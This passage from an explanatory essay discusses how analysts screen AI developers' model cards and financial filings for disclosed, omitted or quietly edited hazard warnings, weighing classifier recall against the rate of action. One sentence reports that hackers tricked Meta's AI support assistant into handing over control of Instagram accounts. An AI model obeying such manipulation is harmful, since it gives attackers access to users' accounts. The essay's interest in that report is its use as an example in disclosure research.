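Suppose developers disclose 50% of hazards and people act on 20% of those they find. With 60% recall, 6% of all hazards lead to action. Raising recall to 95% increases this to 9.5%, while doubling the rate of action to 40%, with recall still at 60%, increases it to 12%. Once recall is 95%, raising it to 100% would add only half a percentage point, but doubling the rate of action would add 9.5 points.

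Allmendinger and colleagues partly support this objection. They attribute changes at three companies to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' disclosures. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a serious accident in October 2023, Snap added safeguards to its chatbot, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite evidence that disclosure can help, since injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

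People must find a warning before they can act on it, which is the usual argument for high recall. But this justifies only enough recall to find each hazard once, so high recall matters most for hazards that a developer mentions in only one place.

Some factors are also easier to improve than others. An analyst can read B's 920 additional passages in a day, but usually can't make a developer disclose more or delay a release. Still, the analyst should check the flags before passing them on. An engineer who receives 905 false alarms along with 95 warnings may start ignoring all of them, which would lower the rate of action even as recall rose.

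Work on the other two problems also needs high recall. A regulator can't credibly accuse a developer of leaving out a hazard without searching the document thoroughly. To show that a company ignored a public warning, someone has to find the warning and establish when it appeared.

### Screening for what is missing

A classifier alone cannot find omissions, because it can only score passages that exist. To find them, a team needs a list of the statements it expects and a way to compare versions of a document.

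The team should write its checklist before reading the document, so that the contents don't influence what the team expects to find. The 24 risk types are a reasonable start. The team can use incident reports to add hazards that developers tend to leave out, and competitors' cards to see what other companies were able to disclose. Coders also need a way to mark items that don't apply to a particular model.

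The checklist items also have to be specific enough. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced the 24 types with seven broad groups, the share of social harms with no disclosure fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the information environment. Coders should also record whether a statement is specific or general, because otherwise a developer can satisfy many items with one sentence that lists a wide range of possible harms.

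When a team reports which hazards developers left out, a missed passage can become a false accusation. Suppose the team checks each of 12 documents for 24 hazards, and the developers have disclosed half of these 288 combinations, each in one passage. With 95% recall, the team would report about 151 omissions, seven of them wrongly. With 60% recall, it would report about 202, 58 of them wrongly. Before recording an omission, someone should read the passages that come closest to the missing statement. Reading 20 passages for each of the 151 apparent omissions, at half a minute per passage, would take about 25 hours.

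Comparing versions can reveal warnings that a developer has removed or weakened, including the unannounced changes that Zhu found in safety frameworks. The team runs the classifier on the old version, then looks for each warning's counterpart in the new one. A person has to judge each removal, because the developer may have fixed the problem. In the securities filings, companies stopped disclosing a risk in seven cases, each after a lawsuit was settled or a temporary arrangement ended.

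Small edits between filings can also be informative. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI work and other projects "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities". In April, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In its next filing, on April 30, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" without acknowledging the attack. A classifier would probably score the two sentences similarly, but comparing them word by word shows that Meta had stopped describing the risk as hypothetical.

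Comparison is harder when the developer changes its measurements. OpenAI says the severity levels in the GPT-5.6 card are similar to those in earlier cards but "not directly comparable", so readers can't tell from the cards alone how the frequency of such actions changed between models. When a new card can't be compared with earlier ones, the team should record that as a change. It should also save dated copies of the cards, because developers can edit them after publication. OpenAI added test results to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, more than three weeks after publishing it.
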